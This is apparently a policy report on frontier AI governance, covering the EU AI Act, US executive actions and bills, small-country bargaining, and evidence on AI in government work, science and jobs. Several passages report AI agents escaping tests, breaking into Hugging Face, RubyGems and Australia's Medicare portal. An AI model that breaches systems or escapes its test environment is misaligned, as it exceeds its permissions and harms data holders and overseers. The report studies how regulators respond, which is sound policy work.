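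The Commission replies that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could therefore argue that a developer who let an agent reach the internet during a test may have failed to assess its risks properly.

The answer may depend on whether the model that escaped was already on sale in the EU. If it was, the developer can hardly claim the exemption for models that have not reached the market. If the developer had never released it, that claim is much stronger. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials of a product for its intended purpose, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was unintended.

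A broad exemption would leave the EU with little influence over a model during the months when its developer understands it least, but a very narrow one might discourage companies from running the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. The Commission could reduce this problem by requiring more secure test environments without punishing developers for the dangers they find during testing.

### Promises and proposals in Washington

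The United States, which hosts both companies, has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

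Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It had no deadlines at first, but in December the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must set up a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

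These dates make it easier to notice a broken promise, but the companies face no penalty for breaking one. They hire their own auditors, who have no deadline for finishing. The White House has considered making the Accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, compares three larger proposals by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by early December.

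| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast abilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

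Schiff's approval requirement would give officials the most power at the moment of release, but it would not cover harm from a model that a company uses only internally. Evaluators inside the company could learn about such a model earlier. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and by then developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is investigating AI developers under its existing power to act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC has ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic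 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The agency can enforce a subpoena by asking a court to order the company to comply. The inquiry could also help enforce voluntary promises. If a company falsely tells the public that an auditor checks its models, the FTC can treat the statement as deception. But it can't punish a company for deceiving the public about a safeguard it never promised.

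### Two failures of voluntary arrangements

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), by the technology outlet Information Age, reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

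The delay mattered even though the damage was small. If the agent had copied patients' records, Australia would have lost about three months in which to warn them and close the security gap. A binding duty to report such a breach within days, backed by a fine, would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to tell Australia.

A legal duty to report incidents does not always ensure that developers report them. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to send the EU a report required by the AI Act after an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code. The Commission could not yet impose fines then. Governments also need ways to find out about incidents that don't depend on the developer, such as monitoring their own portals and protecting employees who report problems. The AI Office now has a secure channel for such employees.

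The other case is a request from the host country. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), on the news site Digg. The agency reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had earlier told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption, the methods that keep messages and payments secret.

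On 5 December the companies responded with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against models that help develop new attacks. They may have agreed to more in private, which outsiders can't check.

Continuing the research may have been the right decision. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that others will make the same discoveries, so slowing the research would not keep them secret. But people worldwide depend on encryption, and two companies made this decision for them. If a request from the world's most powerful government doesn't determine what companies do, a request from Canada or Estonia is even less likely to.

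### A small country's bargaining position

A foreign developer will obey a country's rules if staying in that market is worth more than it costs to comply. Suppose n similar countries share one set of rules. The developer stays if

nπ > K + nv

where π is its yearly profit from each country before compliance, K is the cost of meeting the shared rules, and v is the extra cost in each country.

In a hypothetical small country, a developer sells $20 million a year and keeps $14 million after serving costs and local sales staff. The country requires its own safety tests and documents, which cost $20 million a year, and translation and a local representative cost another $1 million. Many testing and documentation costs are the same for a country of one million people as for a country of 80 million.

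| Yearly amounts in millions of dollars | One country, own tests | One country, accepts others' tests | Eight countries, common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Profit before compliance | 14 | 14 | 112 |
| Tests and documents | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Local costs | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Profit after compliance | −7 | 13 | 84 |

The developer would leave the country that requires its own tests but stay in the eight that share a set of rules. It would stay even if only two countries shared the rules, because together they would bring in $28 million and cost $22 million. If the eight countries each required different tests, the developer would lose $7 million in each.

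A shortage of chips weakens the countries' position because a developer that leaves can use the computing it frees to earn profit elsewhere. If half of that computing could earn as much elsewhere as it did in the eight countries, leaving them all would cost the developer $56 million, still more than the $28 million cost of compliance. If all of it could, the developer would lose nothing by leaving. Anthropic was short of computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a threat to leave a small market would have been fairly believable.

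The developer also has to think about other countries. If it accepts expensive rules in one small market, many other governments might ask for the same. But leaving the market over a reasonable demand, such as prompt warning of a data breach, could alarm customers elsewhere.

In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check and a way for users to object to their data being used for training. Italy was enforcing privacy law that applied across the EU, so OpenAI could expect other EU countries to want similar changes. A country with its own rules and a much smaller market might have waited longer.

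### Using other countries' work

A small state can get most of the benefit of common rules by accepting another authority's assessment. Estonia gets that benefit through the EU. Malawi could accept a developer's EU documents and British test results, and ask only for what they leave out, such as the model's answers in Chichewa to common health questions. It should require the full results, the exact model version and notice of any later restriction. But it can't easily change the tests if they don't suit its needs.

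Liability can make a developer more careful without requiring a regulator to understand every model. If a developer has to pay for the damage its AI agent does, it has a reason to prevent the damage by whatever method works best. Someone still has to prove what caused the harm, and a court in Malawi may struggle to collect money from a company in California. The government can require a local representative and insurance, but these also add to the developer's cost of staying in the country's market.

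The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets people sue an importer or a local representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. It compensates individuals, so a company like Hugging Face would need other law. Soares reports Gori's concern that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A court would then have to decide whether a developer whose agent escaped from a test should be excused from liability or should have secured the test better.

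Rules on users are often the easiest to enforce, since hospitals, banks and ministries can't move abroad to avoid them. A country can require a hospital to check a model before using it and to report the model's mistakes, whoever developed it. Such rules also work for open-weight models, which no company can recall. But a hospital can't retrain Claude or find out what Anthropic left out of its safety tests, so these rules shouldn't make users responsible for faults that only the developer can fix.

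### Are the rules worth the trouble?

Some developers have withheld products because of regulation. In 2024 Meta kept its Llama models that understand images out of the EU, blaming the unpredictable regulatory environment. Such a delay does harm if a better model would have helped doctors or small businesses. Developers are less likely to withhold products when the rules are clear, match those of other countries and leave time to comply, and when they cover a market as large as the EU. If Europeans accounted for an eighth of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $80 billion, leaving the EU would cost it $10 billion of sales a year, much more than the largest possible fine.

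Rules can also arrive too late, and voluntary promises are faster. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on model developers until August 2026, while the companies that signed the Accord in September agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. A legislature can narrow the gap by writing lasting duties into the law, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, and leaving the choice of tests to a code that officials can revise every few months. It can also prepare emergency powers that have a short time limit and allow a quick appeal to a court.

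Regulators may also lack the expertise to enforce the rules. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that 40 people work on safety. These staff have to oversee more than 30 companies, some with thousands of employees. But developers must do much of the work, because the law requires them to produce the evidence that their models are safe. The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape human control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

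The Commission will find it harder to hire outside testers who are expert and independent, because many of the best already work for developers. It must consider any contracts a tester has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. If it rejects everyone who had one, it may have too few experts. It could offer good testers enough steady public work that they don't need the developers' money.

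## How can a government help people work with AI?

Access to a good model speeds up only part of an office's work. In a housing-benefit agency, AI drafts might cut the time caseworkers spend on each letter by more than half. But if one manager has to countersign every letter and can clear only 400 a day, families will wait as long as before.

To get the benefit, the agency has to reorganise the work, perhaps by letting experienced caseworkers sign simple decisions themselves. It also has to teach staff which drafts to distrust, make its rent and income records agree, and pay people to check the results. These costs are easy to leave out of a budget because the supplier's invoice covers only the model.

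Factories had the same problem with electricity. Around 1900, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The larger gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

### Inventing first or using widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry. He argues that how widely a country uses such a technology affects its power more than whether it invented the technology. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that a technology makes a difference only once it spreads to its potential users. Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, records his view that leading countries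 owed their position more to broad education and training than to a monopoly on the newest inventions.

Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated new industries such as synthetic dyes, but the United States spread machine tools through many industries, trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and became the leading economy. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) recalls that Americans in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake them through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan led in memory chips for a time, but American companies used computers in more industries.

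A few cases can't prove the theory. The United States also had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, and Japan's long slump began with a crash in share and land prices.

Frontier AI may also differ from earlier technologies. Unlike the steam engine, AI already does part of the research on its successors. If that research speeds up enough, a country that gets last year's model into wide use could still fall far behind the country with the newest one. A foreign government can also cut off access to a model, as the American export order showed in June 2026. And if AI agents learn to fit themselves into an office's work, broad skills may become less of an advantage.

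These objections matter most to the United States and China, which can realistically compete to be first. Countries like Canada and Estonia can do much more about their own schools and offices than about who leads the frontier. Ding's theory is about rivalry between great powers, so it doesn't imply that a smaller country would gain influence this way. Such a country still has enough reason to use AI well, because doing so may make its people richer and its services better.

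### The state's own staff

Britain has published unusually detailed evaluations of its civil service's use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial in twelve public bodies. Two of the departments involved published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

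| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| People who reported | 7,115 users | 300 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Measure | Each user's estimate of minutes saved per day | A week's diary of tasks | Survey answers from both groups |
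| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | 1.3 hours per document drafted, but a loss of 0.6 hours per scheduling task | 19 minutes a day |

The models are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence of what today's models can do. The results are still useful as lessons in measurement.

In the cross-government trial, users picked a range of minutes for the time they had saved, and the evaluators averaged the midpoints. The Department for Business and Trade asked for more detail and compared the time each task took with the user's guess of how long it would have taken without Copilot. It counted the time as a loss if the user threw the result away or did the task only because Copilot was there. This reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and for brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5.

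The adjusted diary figures add up to about 610 hours in a week, or 24 minutes per respondent per working day, which is close to the cross-government average. But only about a third of the users in each trial replied. If the others saved no time, the averages fall to about 8 minutes in the department and 9 across government.

The department also watched eleven people work, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without, and did it better. In Excel, they took 25 minutes compared with 21, and their work was less accurate. The groups were tiny, but the Excel result conflicts with the diaries, in which people said they saved time on data analysis.

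### Why saved minutes may not become output

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. Some users spent the time on training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but doesn't get more applications processed. Small savings scattered through the day are also hard to use for other tasks.

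The Department for Work and Pensions' estimate is more convincing because it had a comparison group. But staff got licences by volunteering or through a colleague's nomination, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. Although it adjusted for people's jobs and their enthusiasm for AI, users may still have differed from non-users in other ways.

In 2025, the economist Eleanor Dillon and colleagues reported a better test of the same kind of tool, a randomised experiment with about 7,000 workers in 66 companies. People who used the tool spent two hours less a week on email, but the researchers found no change in how much other work they did or what kind. The researchers measured this from software records rather than people's memories.

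AI tools like Copilot may still be worth buying. At Copilot's original list price of $30 a month, a licence costs $360 a year. If an hour of an official's time costs $40, the licence pays for itself by saving 9 useful hours a year, or about two and a half minutes per working day. To check that the time saved is useful, managers should measure finished cases, waiting times and errors, and compare teams chosen at random to get the tool first with teams that don't have it yet.

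Results from 2026 have much the same weakness. In February and March, Britain gave all probation officers in England and Wales a tool called Justice Transcribe, which writes notes of their meetings with people under supervision. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that staff spend less time on notes and that the tool could save 450,000 hours a year. The estimate of hours saved is a model's forecast, not a measurement (Ministry of Justice, 2026).

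The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that the tool has summarised over 1.5 million meetings. In an earlier illustration, the ministry assumed a saving of 10 minutes per meeting, which would add up to over 250,000 hours. But nobody has yet shown that the tool saves 10 minutes per meeting, or that officers spent the saved time preventing crime.

Japan's Digital Agency surveyed officials about its own system, Gennai, and estimated that it saved them 1.83 hours a week, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). That is about 22 minutes a working day, which is surprisingly close to the British figures given how much models have improved since 2024. Nearly a third of the respondents rarely or never used Gennai.

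Training seems to help, though the evidence is weak. In an Australian government trial, 75% of people who had three or more kinds of training felt confident with Copilot, 28 percentage points more than those who had one, according to *Evaluation findings*. That gap may exist only because keen staff took more training. At the UK Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied, while most amounts of formal training made no clear difference.

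Governments also need to publish results sooner. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates an assistant the department built itself. The trial ended in March 2025, but the evaluation came out eighteen months later, after the government had replaced the department.

### People who can supervise a supplier

A ministry that buys AI needs staff who can test a model on the ministry's own work, read the model's logs and tell when a supplier is exaggerating. They don't need to know how to train a frontier model. Someone who has processed housing claims for ten years and learned some programming may be better at these tasks than a brilliant researcher who has never worked on claims.

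Such a team can pay for itself. At the Department for Business and Trade, only 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week. A government with 100,000 licences and the same usage would save $13 million a year at list price if it could cancel the other 36%, while a team of ten specialists at $200,000 each would cost $2 million. The real saving would be smaller, because some people who skip a week do need the tool.

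Governments find it hard to hire AI specialists. About half of the digital and data posts that the British civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The AI Security Institute has offered up to £145,000 for technical posts, which is high for the civil service but far below what AI developers pay. A government can't match those salaries, but it can hire faster, promote specialists without making them manage people, and offer work they can't find elsewhere. It can also bring people in from companies for a year or two, as long as they don't oversee their former employer.

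A government should also train beginners. If AI drafts every letter and an agency stops hiring juniors, the agency will eventually run out of experienced people who can spot a bad draft.

### How a bottleneck moves

Scientists' experience shows what happens when AI speeds up only some stages of a job. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time into more research. Yet more of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

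A laboratory can't finish work faster than its slowest stage allows:

finished results = the smallest of (ideas, experiments, checks)

where each is the number the laboratory can handle in a month. Suppose a laboratory has 10 ideas a month and can test 8, so its backlog grows by 2. If AI doubles the ideas to 20, the backlog grows by 12 a month, but the laboratory still finishes 8 experiments. If it then hires technicians and tests 16, but its senior scientist can check only 12 results, checking becomes the new bottleneck.

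A longer list of ideas can help, because the laboratory can choose the best 8 of 20 to test. How much it helps depends on how well scientists can spot a good idea before testing it.

Other evidence is consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up over half of the scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. However, Google led the survey and OpenAI led the study of messages, and both companies sell AI. The scientists' estimate of hours saved also has the same weakness as the civil servants' estimate.

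A research ministry should find out where work piles up before it buys more AI. If scientists wait three months for a microscope, another microscope may be worth more than a thousand AI subscriptions. In a benefits system, the queue might be at the appeals tribunal, and deciding claims faster would make that queue longer.

### Jobs and wages

AI may affect people who never chose to use it, and young workers have received the most attention. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to study occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in these occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations. Employment of experienced workers stayed steady, and pay changed little.

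The researchers controlled for changes that affected a whole company, since a company in trouble might cut all its staff at once. The decline also remained when they left out technology companies. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) relays a report that an August 2026 update reached a similar conclusion.

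But AI isn't the only possible cause. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) points out that companies are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and raises the possibility that this is an after-effect of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Wilkins's *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (2026) reports a collapse in New York job advertisements for new computer science graduates, but this may have the same cause, since software companies had hired unusually heavily a few years earlier. The figures also cover only one city and one profession.

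Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no general rise in unemployment among recent graduates. In the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this conclusion.

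Both findings could be right. Suppose a tenth of graduates would normally work in highly exposed jobs, and such jobs fall by 16%. Then 1.6% of graduates lose that option. Those who find other work still count as employed, even if a programmer takes a job in a café, so if half of them do, unemployment rises by only 0.8 percentage points. In a survey of 1,500 graduates with 8% unemployment, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so this rise could easily go unnoticed.

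Evidence on pay is even less alarming. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI through 2024. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time with chatbots, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The study predates today's agents, which can do much more of a job on their own.

A government can monitor this cheaply, because employers already report wages to the tax authority. If they also reported each worker's occupation, officials could repeat the Stanford analysis every month for the whole country.

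### What national productivity figures show

National productivity, the value of what a country produces per hour worked, responds slowly to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025. If each of them saved 3% of their working time, as the Danish workers did, and turned all of it into output, national output per hour would rise by about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often changes by more than that for other reasons.

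The main American productivity figure covers only nonfarm businesses, so a better tax office or public school wouldn't raise it directly. Many countries measure the output of some public services by what they cost, so if a tribunal decides more cases for the same money, the figures may show no gain.

A government can still use several years of output figures to test big claims. If AI had doubled the output of half the workforce, the increase would be obvious. But the figures can't show which workers gained, whether a particular training scheme worked, or how much of a rise came from AI.

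### What helps people adjust

Training works best when employers want to hire the people who complete it. Year Up, an American programme for young adults on low incomes, gives them six months of classes in fields such as computer support and finance, followed by a six-month internship. In 2013 and 2014, researchers used a lottery to decide which of 2,544 applicants could join. About a year and a half later, those offered a place were earning $1,895 more per quarter than the others, a gain of 53%. They still earned substantially more five years after the lottery.

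The programme cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid 59% of that for their interns. The remaining $11,600 equalled about a year and a half of the extra earnings.

These results may not hold today. Year Up chose motivated young people and prepared many of them for the junior office jobs that AI now threatens, so it offers little evidence about how to help a 50-year-old accountant who has lost a career. Results also varied among the four organisations in WorkAdvance, a trial of similar training. The most experienced provider raised earnings by about a quarter in the second year, while another had little effect at first. A government should therefore expand a good programme gradually, and stop training people for a job when employers will no longer pay for interns in it.

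Ordinary training grants have a worse record. A large American trial found little evidence that offering them to job seekers raised earnings within two and a half years.

Apprenticeships could ease the shortage of first jobs, because they pay an employer to train someone who isn't yet useful. In an experiment in Uganda, Livia Alfonsi and colleagues compared training inside companies with courses at vocational colleges. Company training brought gains sooner, but they faded. The gains from college lasted, probably because graduates had a certificate to show other employers. An apprenticeship should therefore end in a qualification that other companies recognise.

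The subsidy also needs to reach beginners. After England introduced a tax on large employers to fund apprenticeships in 2017, the number of people starting one fell by about a quarter in a year, and companies spent much of the money on existing staff. Even a subsidy for new hires is expensive if companies would have hired most of them anyway. At $10,000 per apprentice, each extra job costs $50,000 if only one in five apprentices was hired because of the subsidy.

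Wage insurance suits older workers better. If someone loses a job that paid $48,000 and takes one at $40,000, the government pays half the difference, or $4,000 a year, for a limited time. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues studied an American scheme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. They compared people just above and just below the age limit, and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The scheme paid for itself. But a Canadian randomised trial in the 1990s found only a small effect, and wage insurance does nothing for a graduate who never got a first job.

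Small firms need advice on using AI more than they need software. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 business owners an AI adviser on their phones. It made no difference on average, but owners who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse, partly because they asked for help with harder problems. Discounts alone may not persuade firms to buy software. Britain offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved software in 2022 and closed the scheme early because few used it. A visiting adviser who helps a shop choose one task for AI and check the result would cost more per firm but might prevent bad decisions.

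Consulting workers is inexpensive, but a legal right to consultation doesn't change much by itself. In 1991, Finland gave employees of larger companies a right to representation, which had at most small effects on pay and job quality.

What workers stand to lose may matter more. In Pakistan, David Atkin and colleagues gave football makers a cutting tool that wasted less material, but few companies adopted it. Cutters were paid per piece, and the new tool slowed them down at first. When the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in each company about a month's pay for showing that the tool worked, more companies adopted it. A benefits office could similarly promise not to cut jobs because of time AI saves in the first two years, and let caseworkers use some of that time for training.
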